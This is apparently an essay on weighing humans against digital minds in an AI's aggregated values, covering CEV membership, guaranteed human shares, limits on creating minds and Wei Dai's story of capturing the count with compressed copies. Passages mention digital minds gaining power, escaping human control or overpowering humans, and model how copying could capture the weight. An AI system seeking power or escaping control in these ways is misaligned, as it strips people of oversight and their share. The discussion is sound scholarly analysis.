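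Many philosophers want something in between. Voorhoeve (2014) begins *How should we aggregate competing claims?* with two common judgments. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. A plain sum cannot match both judgments, because enough minor harms always add up to more than a death. *On Limited Aggregation* uses the name "Limited Aggregation" for the view that adding claims is acceptable in some conflicts but not in others.

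Voorhoeve's principle of "Aggregate Relevant Claims" is a version of this view. Mann (2026) defends a view of this type, called the "Relevance View", and explains that claims have to be compared in pairs. A weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if it is close enough in strength to be relevant. Relevant claims can add up, but a mild headache is so minor compared with a death that no number of mild headaches can outweigh a death.

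Philosophers disagree about why small claims are excluded. Hart's *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (2024) lists several explanations, including that it would be disrespectful to a dying person to consider someone else's lost finger. *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017) proposes that we count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with her desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. Since this test requires us to identify with each person separately, it responds directly to the objection about separateness.

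Limited aggregation would prevent some kinds of swamping. Suppose a trillion digital minds each slightly dislike the existence of humans, and that this dislike counts for 1 while a human life counts for 100. The digital minds' total is 1,000 billion and the total for 8.3 billion humans is 830 billion, so a plain sum favours letting humanity die. Limited aggregation gives the dislike no weight against a human life, however many minds share it.

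Limited aggregation does not protect humans in this way if the digital minds have as much to lose as humans do. A digital mind that faces deletion because it cannot pay for electricity has a claim against death. If that claim is as strong as a human's, a trillion such claims outweigh those of 8.3 billion humans by 120 to one. If deletion is only half as bad as a human death, it is presumably still serious enough to be weighed against one, and the digital minds' claims outweigh the humans' by 60 to one. Such conflicts could easily arise if competition drove wages down to the cost of running a digital mind. Limited aggregation would also count against humans in some cases. If the energy that kept one digital mind alive could instead make human homes very slightly warmer, the extra warmth would not outweigh that mind's life, no matter how many humans benefited.

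Limited aggregation also has a structural problem that could matter for an AI that makes many decisions. In a plain sum, a side that wins two separate conflicts also wins if the AI treats them as one. Joe Horton argues that limited aggregation must either break this pattern or accept the odd result that a losing group can overtake a winning one even though the winning group has gained more and stronger claims. Hart replies that this does not defeat the view. But if an AI's rule broke the pattern, its verdict could depend on whether it settled two conflicts together or one at a time.

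### Moret's doubts about trying it

Moret calls his reasons for sentientist CEV pro tanto, meaning that other reasons could outweigh them. He thinks it's unclear whether they do, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should try to build it.

Moret worries about near misses, in which an attempt to build a good AI goes slightly wrong and produces something terrible. An AI that valued digital minds might create a great many of them and then fail to detect their suffering, or give it too little weight. An error could also reverse the AI's goal, making it maximise the opposite of what all sentient beings want. Moret suggests that a less ambitious goal might lead to milder accidents, since the AI would be less likely to create so many minds. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, in which an AI that disregards digital minds creates them in vast numbers as simulations and subroutines. Near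 misses therefore count against sentientist CEV only if it would lead to more suffering minds by accident than ordinary CEV would through neglect.

Moret also worries about backlash. Some of the people who control the decision may strongly prefer ordinary CEV, and trying to impose the wider version could provoke opposition that leaves animals and digital minds worse off than if nobody had tried. People who expected other beings' interests to swamp their own would have a motive to resist, even if they accepted that those interests were real.

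## The case for counting only people now alive

An AI that extrapolated only the wishes of living humans would avoid most of this resistance, because nobody able to block the project would lose influence to animals or machines. Yudkowsky has given this as one of several reasons for starting with humans alone. He argues that the extrapolated wishes of people now alive should settle whether anyone else gets a say, not that other beings don't matter.

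### Leaving the decision to extrapolated humans

In the 2004 proposal, the majority's volition decides, once the AI is running, whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. The Arbital page, which Moret cites as Yudkowsky's, applies the same reasoning to all mammals. On this reasoning, leaving mammals out of the base at the start does no harm if they ought to have a say, because people who knew more and had thought longer would see this and the AI would then include them. But if they ought not to have a say, putting them in the base from the start would supposedly be a permanent and disastrous mistake.

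Whether the mistake would be permanent depends on how much weight the added beings hold. To narrow the base later, the AI would need the support of the beings already in it, including those it was about to remove. Humans could outvote animals that held 10% of the weight, but not animals that held 99%. The argument is therefore strong against admitting a population large enough to swamp humans, but much weaker against giving animals a small share.

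Leaving animals out could be permanent too. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of humanity is "nice". The other 80% might vote to let anyone with computing power use it however they like, including to create innocent sentient beings and torture them. They might also rewrite the process to count only themselves. He calls this "a real possibility". The tortured minds would have no vote to change the rule.

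The claim that nothing is lost therefore also assumes that humans would not get this wrong after ideal reflection. According to Arbital, if people's extrapolated volitions don't choose to include animals, then including them "wasn't right". This relies on a theory of ethics in which "right" means, roughly, what the speaker would want after learning all the facts and hearing all the arguments. Someone who thinks it is wrong to torture a digital mind, whatever humans would conclude, has no reason to accept the assumption. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's remark in 2004 that a CEV has "no moral authority" and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

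Moret makes a different argument about the same weakness. If keeping animals out of the base matters, it is presumably because including them would change what the AI does. But then we cannot assume that animals would receive equal consideration whether or not they are included.

To guard against a selfish majority, Arbital suggests a check by the people who contributed to the project. The AI would first extrapolate the volition of everyone on Earth, then test whether the contributors' extrapolated volition approves of the result. If it doesn't, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore others if given unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated volition rejects that result too, the AI would shut down. This gives digital minds some protection if the contributors care about them more than most people do, but it also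 gives a small group a veto over humanity's future.

### Spending one's own influence

People who care about animals could use their share of influence to protect them. Arbital describes this with Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, in which a group that cares greatly about one decision can concentrate its limited influence there. Suppose 5% of people oppose cruelty to animals, each 30 times as strongly as each of the others wants to practise it. For every 100 people, the opposition then totals 150 and the support 95, so the opponents win. According to Arbital, most people will probably have little to gain from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide for them, so a small group of determined opponents should be enough to prevent it.

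People who care about animals must give up influence over other matters to get something they think animals should have had anyway. Arbital treats this as fair, because other people may not share that view and the programmers have no special reason to side with either group. A vegan might reply that nobody expects a woman to rely on her brother to use part of his vote for her.

Bargaining over shares also depends on what happens when the bargaining fails. In a note from 2023, Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in Bostrom's original version, where each member has a random chance of becoming dictator if no deal is reached. Suppose 1% of people would genuinely like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If talks fail, everyone else can expect

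0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% could therefore demand the whole future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out a random dictator as the fallback. A tiny minority can thus take over an aggregate that contains only humans, without outnumbering anyone.

### A boundary that rivals can accept in advance

None of this explains why the base should include all of humanity. Arbital concedes that the worry about permanent mistakes would equally justify the contributors in extrapolating only themselves, since their extrapolated volitions would include everyone else if that were right. The reason for including everyone from the start is political. Other people would be angry if a few programmers took charge of the world, and might fight to prevent it, whereas nonhuman mammals will neither sponsor the project nor withdraw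 their support.

Arbital presents "the people who are still alive" as a Schelling point, an option people can settle on because it stands out. It compares the situation to two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both might accept a method for finding the answer, especially before they know the answer. Similarly, Alice will struggle to persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition and not Bob's. All three can more easily agree on extrapolating everyone's volition.

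Yudkowsky tests the idea by imagining terrorists who are clever enough to build a safe superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. He asks what advice they would give him if he were building it instead. They couldn't persuade him to extrapolate only Muslims' preferences, so they would tell him to include the whole world. He would give them the same advice, and concludes that he should follow it himself.

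The political argument also explains why the dead are left out. Arbital gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who can't object to being excluded. It might be nice to include him, and extrapolated humans can do so if they wish.

A blunter version of the argument drops fairness. The base then includes only those whose cooperation the builders need, regardless of their moral status. This avoids the difficult question of which animals are sentient, but it gives the powerless no claim of their own. A cow can't help or obstruct an AI project, so her interests count only if someone with power cares about them. If powerful AI systems existed and the builders came to need their cooperation, the builders would have to include them, whether or not they were sentient.

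The need for cooperation doesn't lead naturally to equal weights either. A head of state can obstruct a project far more than a subsistence farmer can, and might demand a much larger share for agreeing to it. The commenter on Arbital who listed rival ways of weighting people makes a similar objection. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal weight would take a great deal of influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The commenter compares the problem to becoming dictator of the world tomorrow, when people would have justified complaints whether you redistributed all resources equally or left everything as it is.

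Giving every living person equal weight is only one of several rules people could agree on. It is simple enough for outsiders to check, and allowing one exception would lead to demands for others. If vegans can add animals, others will want to add their ancestors or future generations. Equal weight is therefore a useful standard for holding the powerful to account, though it is a poor prediction of what they would agree to among themselves.

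### Infants, uncontacted peoples and animals

Many humans have no more power over an AI project than animals do. Arbital still counts young children, uncontacted tribes and any cryonics patients (people frozen after death in the hope of later revival) whom future technology could retrieve. It gives four reasons: ignoring powerless living people seems more like being "a jerk" than ignoring the dead does, these people will be present in the future the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

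Moret replies that if it is unfair to exclude humans for being powerless, it is unfair to exclude animals for the same reason. Animals and digital minds will also be present in the future. The risk of offending relatives may explain why a baby is included, but it doesn't explain including an uncontacted tribe, whose members' relatives are mostly in the tribe and wouldn't know about the exclusion. Moret also points out that extrapolating a single person would be even simpler, and nobody thinks that makes it better.

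He also asks what would have happened if people had made this choice long ago. Excluding many powerless humans might not have seemed unfair then, and we would now wish the designers had considered the moral reasons instead of following social convention. This is a serious objection to defending the boundary because it seems natural. It is a weaker objection to someone who claims only that people today can agree on the boundary, but that person cannot also claim that it is fair to those it excludes.

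Infants are also hard to extrapolate, because doing so takes more than giving them facts. Yudkowsky notes that nothing in a six-month-old's mind guides it towards becoming an adult human. Its genes and parents do that. An AI that extrapolated the infant's wishes alone might turn it into something no parent would recognise, so he prefers a collective process in which other people's wishes can affect how the child develops. The problem is worse for squirrels, because children at least have a normal course of development for the AI to follow.

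### Uploads and cutoff dates

"Living human" is a clear category today, but it may not stay clear. An upload would be a working copy of a person's mind, made by scanning their brain and run on a computer. If uploads count as human, the malicious man with his trillion copies could take over the base. If they don't count, people lose their say by uploading, even if they remember their whole lives and want the same things as before. Excluding uploads would be hard to reconcile with the principle of substrate non-discrimination, which Yudkowsky proposed with Bostrom. It would also create an odd problem for cryonics patients, since one proposed way to revive them is to scan their brains.

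Designers could have the AI first extrapolate the preferences of people who are uncontroversially human, to decide only which beings should belong to the base. The AI would then extrapolate the preferences of everyone those people included. This avoids relying on the programmers' definition of "human", but it doesn't rule out swamping, because the people consulted first might admit every upload.

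Another option is for the AI to count only people alive on a cutoff date before uploading was possible, so that nobody could gain influence by making copies later. But it is unclear why the date should be this year and not 1900, when about a quarter of humanity lived in Europe and about 8% in Africa. Today the figures are roughly 9% and 19%. If a century of population growth may give Africans more weight in the total, uploads can ask why their own growth should not do the same for them.

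One answer is that the people of 1900 are dead and an AI could not read their minds, but it could still reweight the living to match the populations of 1900. A better answer is that families in the twentieth century did not have children to sway an AI. That would justify excluding copies that someone made to sway one, but not copies that a company made because it needed more workers.

The best case for a recent cutoff date is practical, since any past date removes the reward for multiplying and the most recent one excludes the fewest living people. But about 130 million babies are born each year, so a cutoff ten years before the AI started would still exclude more than a billion children, even though Arbital's reasons for including infants apply to all of them. To include the children but exclude the copies, the designers would need a rule about how a being came to exist. Such a rule might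 be defensible as a limit on voting power, but it would lack the simplicity that was supposed to make agreement easy.

### If humans choose to hand everything over

Even a perfect boundary would protect human influence only at the start, because extrapolated humans might accept the utilitarian case for transferring all resources to digital minds. Yudkowsky argues that at least some of the key decisions rightly belonged to the six billion people then alive, because they carried the "seed complexity" from which the future would grow. He does not think they matter more because they came first, and he writes that a future of "trillions or quadrillions or octillions of lives" might seem far more important than they were.

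A simple model shows how much agreement it would take for humans to give nearly everything away. Suppose the AI adds up human preferences alone, and humans keep a share h of all resources. A fraction p of people are impartial maximisers who want everything to go to digital minds, so their satisfaction is 1 − h. The rest want humans to keep as much as possible. Their satisfaction rises by an equal amount with each tenfold increase in h, from 0 when humans keep a millionth to 1 when they keep everything. The average satisfaction is

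p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 + log₁₀ h / 6)

which is highest when h is about (1 − p) / (13.8p), provided p is at least 7%. If half of humanity are impartial maximisers, humans keep about 7% of the resources. If 90% are, humans keep 0.8%, and if 99% are, 0.07%. Even 0.07% could be plenty in a rich enough future, so where resources can be divided, humans end up with nothing only if they are almost unanimous. On an indivisible question, a bare majority could be enough.

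Near-unanimity is possible, since CEV extrapolates people as though they had "grown up farther together". But Yudkowsky's 2004 rules include a safeguard. If our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand, he thinks this would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. An AI following this rule would hesitate to give the Earth away because our future selves wanted it to, if we could not understand why. But the case for impartial maximising is understandable. Shulman and Bostrom explain it in a few sentences, and many people who reject it can still follow it. The safeguard might therefore do little to stop people who accepted the case after long reflection.

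Arbital's argument for the human-only base is that extrapolated humans would give other beings influence if that was right. Anyone who defends the base on those grounds would have to count the result as a success even if humans handed nearly everything over to other beings. Our horror at that result would not show that it was a mistake. Yudkowsky expects something about the future to horrify us however well things go, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800.

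Some people would refuse even after ideal reflection, and they could still complain that the majority was giving away their share as well as its own. The AI could meet this objection by letting each person give away only their own share. It is harder to answer people who would refuse today but whose extrapolated selves would agree. If an AI takes someone's home because a wiser version of them would have donated it, it is a stretch to say that they donated it. Yudkowsky says that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, though he thinks different precautions apply to an AI.

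The handover would also be hard to reverse, because humans who had given up their resources and influence could not simply vote to get them back. This difficulty was the reason for caution about including animals at the start, and it is equally a reason for extrapolated humans to keep some of their resources and influence.

Such a handover doesn't count against the human-only base if swamping is bad because other beings decide humanity's fate, since the base solves that problem. But if swamping is bad because it leaves humans with nothing, the base gives them no guarantee, and they would need a rule that even their own extrapolated wishes could not overturn. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity's volition would add a Bill of Rights to whatever replaced the first version of CEV, perhaps one that bound people forever. He refuses to write it himself because, if he wrote down ten rights, he would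 expect to get at least three wrong.

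## The case for a guaranteed human share and limits on creating minds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest one possible form of such a right, in which people would reserve a small part of all resources for humans and let digital minds have the rest. Digital minds would then have claims of their own, which they would lack if the AI counted only human preferences, but the reserved share would set a fixed limit on how much humans could lose.

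### Three ways to divide the future

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, and policy B gives all of them to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

A total utilitarian would consider C about 99.99% as good as B. If each unit of resources adds as much well-being as the last, giving up 0.01% of the resources reduces well-being by about 0.01%. If a digital mind lives as well as a human on a 120th of the resources, A yields less than 1% as much well-being as B.

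Shulman and Bostrom estimate that, from an ordinary human point of view, C may be over 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich.

If these figures are right, people who don't know which side will prevail have a strong reason to settle on C. Tomasik (2013) observes in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals for power may each expect more from a compromise than from a fight in which the winner takes everything. If each side gets roughly nothing when the other wins outright, humans should gamble on A only if their chance of winning is above 90%, and utilitarians should gamble on B only if theirs is above 99.99%. C also protects against moral error, since someone who thinks total utilitarianism is probably true gives up very little to guard against its being false.

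### What the 90% figure assumes

The utilitarian figure is simple arithmetic, but the human one depends on how quickly people's wants level off as they get richer. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume that most people's wants level off fairly quickly. They think the same holds for power, since most people would rather be sure of running their own life than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. In one of their examples, the world economy grows by a factor of 50 to 75, and 5% of it would then pay everyone $40,000 a year.

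How fast wants level off matters a great deal. Policy A would raise human living standards above today's, and the table below shows how much of that gain humans would still get under policy C. It assumes that the human population stays the same and that the economy is equally large under both policies.

| How satisfaction grows with wealth | Economy 100,000 times today's | A trillion times | 10^32 times |
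|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches a ceiling (1 − 1/x, where x is wealth relative to today's) | 90% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Rises equally with each doubling (logarithmic) | 20% | 67% | 88% |
| Rises equally with each unit (linear) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The last column is roughly the factor by which energy use would grow if people captured the full output of every star they could reach. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10^18 to 10^20. Even with that much growth, logarithmic wants don't quite reach 90%. The estimate therefore depends on wants that come close to a ceiling, which wishes about the world at large may never do.

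Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives two reasons to expect more linear wants in future. Very rich people will already have satisfied the wants that level off, so they may turn to those that don't. Long reflection with the help of AI might also lead more people to adopt such values. Where one side's wants do level off, Forethought thinks a deal could satisfy both sides almost completely. People with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, for example, while total utilitarians had every other accessible galaxy. The utilitarians would give up something over 10^11 stars, which is far less than 0.01% of what they could otherwise have. But if both sides have linear wants, whatever one side gains is a full loss to the other, and a compromise probably achieves little more than splitting the resources would.

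Humans and digital minds could still both gain by agreeing to produce something together, but only if they valued some of the same things. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the example of people who would each spend everything on simulations of themselves. They could instead agree to produce something they all value. Each person values it a thousand times less than the simulations but gets a million times as much of it, and so ends up a thousand times better off.

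### A fixed share or a fixed multiplier

Another way to protect humans is to count each of them k times. With H humans and N others, the human share of the weight is then

kH / (kH + N)

If each human's preferences are multiplied by k, humans keep at least half the weight only while the other minds number no more than k times the human population. That requires a k of about 120 against a trillion other minds and about 1,200 against ten trillion. If the designers fixed k at 120, the human share would fall to 9% against ten trillion other minds and to 1% against a hundred trillion. A fixed multiplier therefore only delays swamping, and anyone who can create enough minds can cancel its effect.

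A fixed share s does not erode in this way, because k rises with N:

k = s / (1 − s) × N / H

The formula also shows that a fixed share is troubling, because every new digital mind increases each human's weight relative to each digital mind's. If s is 0.01% and there are 83 quadrillion digital minds, one human counts for as much as a thousand of them.

A strict share of 0.01% would give humans less weight than equal counting unless there were more than about 83 trillion others. With a trillion others, for example, equal counting gives humans 0.8% of the weight, about 80 times as much. The guarantee therefore makes more sense as a minimum than as a fixed allocation.

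Policy C also reserves resources for humans, and giving humans a share of the weight may not secure them. If everyone's utility is linear in resources, an AI maximising a weighted sum still gives everything to whoever has the highest product of weight and efficiency. Humans then get everything or nothing, depending on whether k exceeds the digital minds' advantage in efficiency. To guarantee humans a share of resources, designers would have to make it a constraint, so that the AI set it aside before maximising anything. They would also have to handle choices that can't be divided, perhaps by leaving some of them, such as whether to take the Earth apart, to humans alone.

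### Why the share needs limits on creation

Equal transfers fail if anyone can create as many recipients as they like. Suppose a basic income fund of $83 trillion a year pays each of 8.3 billion humans $10,000. If a trillion digital minds gain an equal claim, everyone gets about $82 a year. If a human needs at least $1,000 a year to survive and a digital mind needs a 120th of that, or about $8, the humans starve while the digital minds live comfortably. Distributing the fund according to benefit would be even worse for humans, because $8 buys a digital mind a year of life but a human only three days.

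Reserving part of the fund for humans would save them but would not help the digital minds. As the number of digital minds approached ten trillion, each one's stipend would fall until it only covered the cost of running that mind. Limits on creating digital minds therefore protect them as well as humans.

Shulman and Bostrom mention two such limits. Creators could post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or governments could issue a fixed quota of permits. A bond protects public funds, but it does little to limit numbers when minds are cheap. At $8 a year, fifty years of support cost about $400, so a creator with $1 billion could pay for 2.5 million minds. If each had a vote, they could decide many elections. A quota limits numbers no matter who pays, but existing minds would have a motive to set it too low because that would protect their own incomes. A total utilitarian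 might also object that a strict quota prevents many good lives, a loss that could be far larger than the 0.01% given to humans.

Bostrom and Shulman go further in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a later list of tentative claims. They argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify one person, one vote. They would also forbid creating minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, since a company that makes minds for profit may lack a parent's concern for them.

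Enforcement would be intrusive because people could create or abuse minds unseen on a private computer. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society would need to be able to monitor any hardware capable of running them. They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a machine, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. They also accept that societies might limit the political power of illegally made copies, even though the copies would have the same moral status as similar minds. Such limits would penalise copies for something their creator did, but without them the creator would still get the votes he wanted.

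### Minimum allocations and compatible wishes

Bostrom and Shulman suggest several minimum allocations for humans, and they regard the case for each as plausible but weaker than the one before. The first is that everyone should have access to at least a "fantastically good life". The second is that everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them. The third is that humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10%, and that this share should be widely distributed.

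These minimums differ in how they respond to growth. A fantastically good life might take a fixed amount of resources, which becomes a smaller fraction of the total as the economy expands. A quadrillionth of everything per person would be between 1,000 and 100,000 stars, on the estimate by Bostrom and colleagues. For 8.3 billion people, that adds up to about 0.0008% of everything, less than a tenth of the human share under policy C. But the combined share grows with the human population, and a quadrillion humans would be entitled to the whole universe. A fixed 10% avoids this problem, but by a total utilitarian's count it loses a thousand times as much value as C does.

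They also say that people should prefer to create minds whose combined preferences do not conflict strongly with those of existing beings or other future minds, especially if the new minds will be powerful. This would help most with indivisible choices. A trillion digital minds that are happy for the Earth to stay intact pose no threat to it, however much their preferences weigh. The rule's weakness is that it favours whatever existing beings want. In a society that depended on forced labour, for example, it would have been a reason to create only workers who didn't object.

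*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* criticises the list as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, like an adaptation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to beings it doesn't fit. This criticism has some force against the minimums, because they assume separate individuals who can each hold a share, and it may be unclear how many individuals a group of linked copies contains.

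### Political rights for minds that can be copied

Some recent proposals would give digital minds legal protection without necessarily giving them votes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. It also suggests design standards, such as requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests freely, refuse tasks for good reasons and say if they want to leave their situation. But it warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital minds more legitimate power. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* similarly warns that AI systems could exploit badly designed protections to gain power or escape human control.

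Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, opposes any legal personhood for AI, whether the "thin" kind that lets companies own property and go to court or the "thick" kind that includes political rights. He argues that "one person, one vote" assumes nobody can mass-produce persons, but someone could copy an AI system thousands or millions of times overnight. He cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always be treated as a tool, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The answers concern AI systems in general, so they may not predict how people would treat a mind they believed could suffer.

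The ease of copying AI minds is a good reason to limit how many votes someone can create, but a weaker reason to deny a vote to a mind that nobody has copied. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, an imagined AI whose mind resembles an ordinary adult's. She lives under human laws but cannot vote, own property or sign contracts, and her makers do not let her form political views. She seems to have the same interest in taking part in politics as anyone else.

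Howells-Whitaker (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, draws on the political philosopher John Rawls to make a stronger claim. For Rawls, anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of a good life is a full and equal member of society. Howells-Whitaker argues that an AI could have both capacities without being sentient. He doesn't think current systems have them, but thinks it may soon be possible to design ones that do. If he is right, a permanent human privilege needs a justification that such AIs could reasonably accept, and humans having arrived first is unlikely to be enough.

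A guaranteed share might be easier to justify to digital minds than a human monopoly on votes. Digital minds could have full votes over their own affairs and the other 99.99% of resources, but none over the human share. Humans would then be somewhat like Icelanders today, a small population that the rest of the world can't outvote on how to run its own country.

### Weights set by bargaining power

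Digital minds might also accept the human share because humans could cause trouble if denied it. Under a contractarian rule, each party's weight depends on what it could obtain by bargaining. A group's size alone then adds little to its weight, since even a trillion minds have nothing to bargain with if they can neither help nor harm anyone.

We can use the earlier figures to work out when such a bargain would hold. Let p be the chance that humans would win an outright fight, and ignore the damage a fight would do. Humans prefer C to fighting if p is below 90%, and digital minds who want to maximise total well-being prefer it if p is above 0.01%. Between these limits, both sides do better with the bargain. If humans lose so much power that p falls below 0.01%, the digital minds no longer have a selfish reason to keep it.

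Contractarian weights therefore protect outnumbered humans only if digital minds do not also overpower them. Shulman and Bostrom say that this approach comes "perilously close" to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable whether or not the vulnerable can bargain. Under this approach, humans could claim almost everything today, while digital minds have no power, but would deserve almost nothing if the positions later reversed. Humans have the most to gain from settling the terms before digital minds exist to negotiate.

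### What would hold the bargain together

An early settlement would have to last. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations keep happening at their usual rate, but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If a society has one such upheaval per century of its members' experience, and they live a thousand times faster than humans, humans will face ten a year. They also note that most future resources lie in space, and that a society with access to them could soon become far larger than one without it.

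They suggest that "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement, could make institutions extremely stable, but each side would have to trust the bot. The two sides could build it together, though the less capable side might miss a flaw the other had hidden in it. Alternatively, the less capable side could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it. In a bargain with superintelligent minds, humans would be the less capable side and might be unable to design a good enough bot.

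If a single AI already controls the outcome, its designers could make the human share a constraint that no majority can remove. This would solve the problem of enforcement, but any mistake in the constraint would also be permanent. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. One compromise would be to let humans give up their share later but let nobody else take it from them. Humans could still be extorted into giving it up, however. In an example from Forethought, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her some of his resources. People could lose most of their guaranteed share this way, unless the AI also prevented such threats.

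### Designing minds that endorse the bargain

Perhaps the surest protection would be a majority that wants to keep the bargain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of digital minds that have very good lives, support the bargain, and design later generations to support it too. They compare humans in this future to minorities that societies already protect at considerable expense, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

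This would work only if people also controlled who created new minds. Suppose one digital mind in a million lacks the loyalty, and the number of such minds doubles each year relative to the rest. They would make up half the population after about twenty years.

Designing minds to agree may also be wrong in itself. Many people would object if parents genetically engineered a child to support a particular political settlement, even if they approved of teaching the child to respect it. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences with digital minds. Parents can leave a child's natural inclinations alone, but programmers may have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also have deeper desires that conflict with the added one, whereas a digital mind could have a light concern for humans that never troubled it.

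These replies make it easier to accept designing the minds' preferences, but the minds' agreement still isn't evidence that the terms are fair, because the same methods could produce minds that were content to give humans everything. Bostrom and Shulman say that engineered consent does not reliably protect an AI, and they advise against creating minds that would probably lead miserable lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist. Whether the bargain is fair therefore has to depend on what the digital minds get. Under policy C, they get good lives and nearly all the resources, so their agreement is much less suspicious than that of a mind designed to enjoy servitude.

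## Can someone capture the count by making copies?

A guaranteed human share protects ordinary people only if nobody can take it over. In a 2010 short story by Wei Dai, a computer engineer, a malicious man has a trillion copies of himself. If uploads count as human, he could take over the share.

In the story, set in 2045, a man Dai calls Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first superintelligent AI. His rivals have nearly finished testing theirs, and it will carry out CEV in a week. Dr. Evil can scan a brain and run it as an upload, but his uploads think too slowly to help him catch up. He realises he doesn't need to catch up, because CEV is meant to give every human the same weight, and an upload of a human is presumably human. A trillion uploads of himself would leave everyone else with less than 1% of the total weight.

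He has room to store only a few hundred copies. But a computer can compress a trillion identical files into little more space than one. Since the AI might treat identical copies as a single person, he gives each copy an experience no other copy has had. The copies still have nearly all their data in common, so the archive just fits on his machines, and he waits for the week to pass.

Each step exploits a different gap in the rule. Uploading works because the rule defines humans by their minds. Copying works because every new being gets full weight, no matter who made it or why. Giving the copies unique experiences works because any difference would be enough to pass a test of distinctness. Compression works because a being needs no minimum amount of computing power to count. Dr. Evil also knows when the count will happen. The designers could keep the date secret, but the public would have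 good reason to distrust people who were secretly preparing to hand the world to an AI.

A trillion copies of Dr. Evil might not cooperate. If each wants to rule the world himself, their wishes conflict, and the other 8.3 billion people might prevail under a rule that rewards agreement. Dr. Evil can avoid this by choosing a wish that doesn't refer to the wisher. Bostrom and Shulman note that copying an AI with such "non-indexical" goals produces a population with identical motives. Copies who all want the original Dr. Evil to rule, or who all want everyone to follow a certain religion, agree completely. Extrapolation might make him kinder, but nobody can rely on that.

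Dai had come to suspect that the philosophical basis of CEV is seriously wrong, and he meant the story as further evidence of this, not as a request for a technical fix. He takes that basis to be preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as fully as possible, whoever has them. If Dai is right, Dr. Evil hasn't cheated but has shown what the theory implies when preferences are easy to manufacture.

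### When copying pays

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when someone would have a reason to try this. Suppose full control of the aggregate is worth V to a maker, and a fraction of control is worth the same fraction of V. Each copy costs c, there are H other people, and he makes x copies who want what he wants. Ignoring his own single vote, his gain is

V x / (x + H) − c x

The first copy adds about V/H and costs c, so copying pays whenever V is greater than cH, the cost of making one copy for every living person. He should continue until the next copy adds only c. That happens when VH / (x + H)² = c, so the best number of copies is

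x = √(VH/c) − H

Everyone else then keeps the fraction √(cH/V) of the weight.

| Prize V, as a multiple of cH | Copies per living person | Weight left to everyone else | Spending, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 1% | 1% |

Suppose a copy costs $8, as a year of running a digital mind did in the basic income example, and the prize is worth $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. Then cH, the cost of one copy for every human, is about $66 billion, and the prize is about 1,500 times that. The maker does best by spending $2.5 trillion on 314 billion copies, which would hold 97% of the weight. Nobody has that much to spend, but $66 billion would buy half the weight. Compression makes the attack even cheaper, because fitting a trillion copies into the space of a few hundred cuts the storage cost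 of each by a factor of billions.

For an all-or-nothing choice, he needs just over H copies if everyone else opposes him equally strongly. These also cost about cH, so the threshold is the same. If people are divided, he needs far fewer. With humanity split 51 to 49, about 166 million copies, costing $1.3 billion, would reverse the result.

Other people can copy themselves too. Suppose n rivals with equal stakes do so, and make so many copies that the rest of humanity hardly counts. If S is the total number of copies, each rival stops when V(S − x)/S² = c. Since the rivals are alike, S = nx, and each makes (n − 1)V/(n²c) copies. Together they spend

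(n − 1)/n × V

This is a standard result in the economics of contests. Two rivals spend half the prize between them, and ten spend 90% of it. Each of the ten gets a tenth of the weight but, after costs, gains only 1% of V. They would all be better off if each made a tenth as many copies, but any one of them could then gain by making more. The rest of humanity loses nearly everything in either case.

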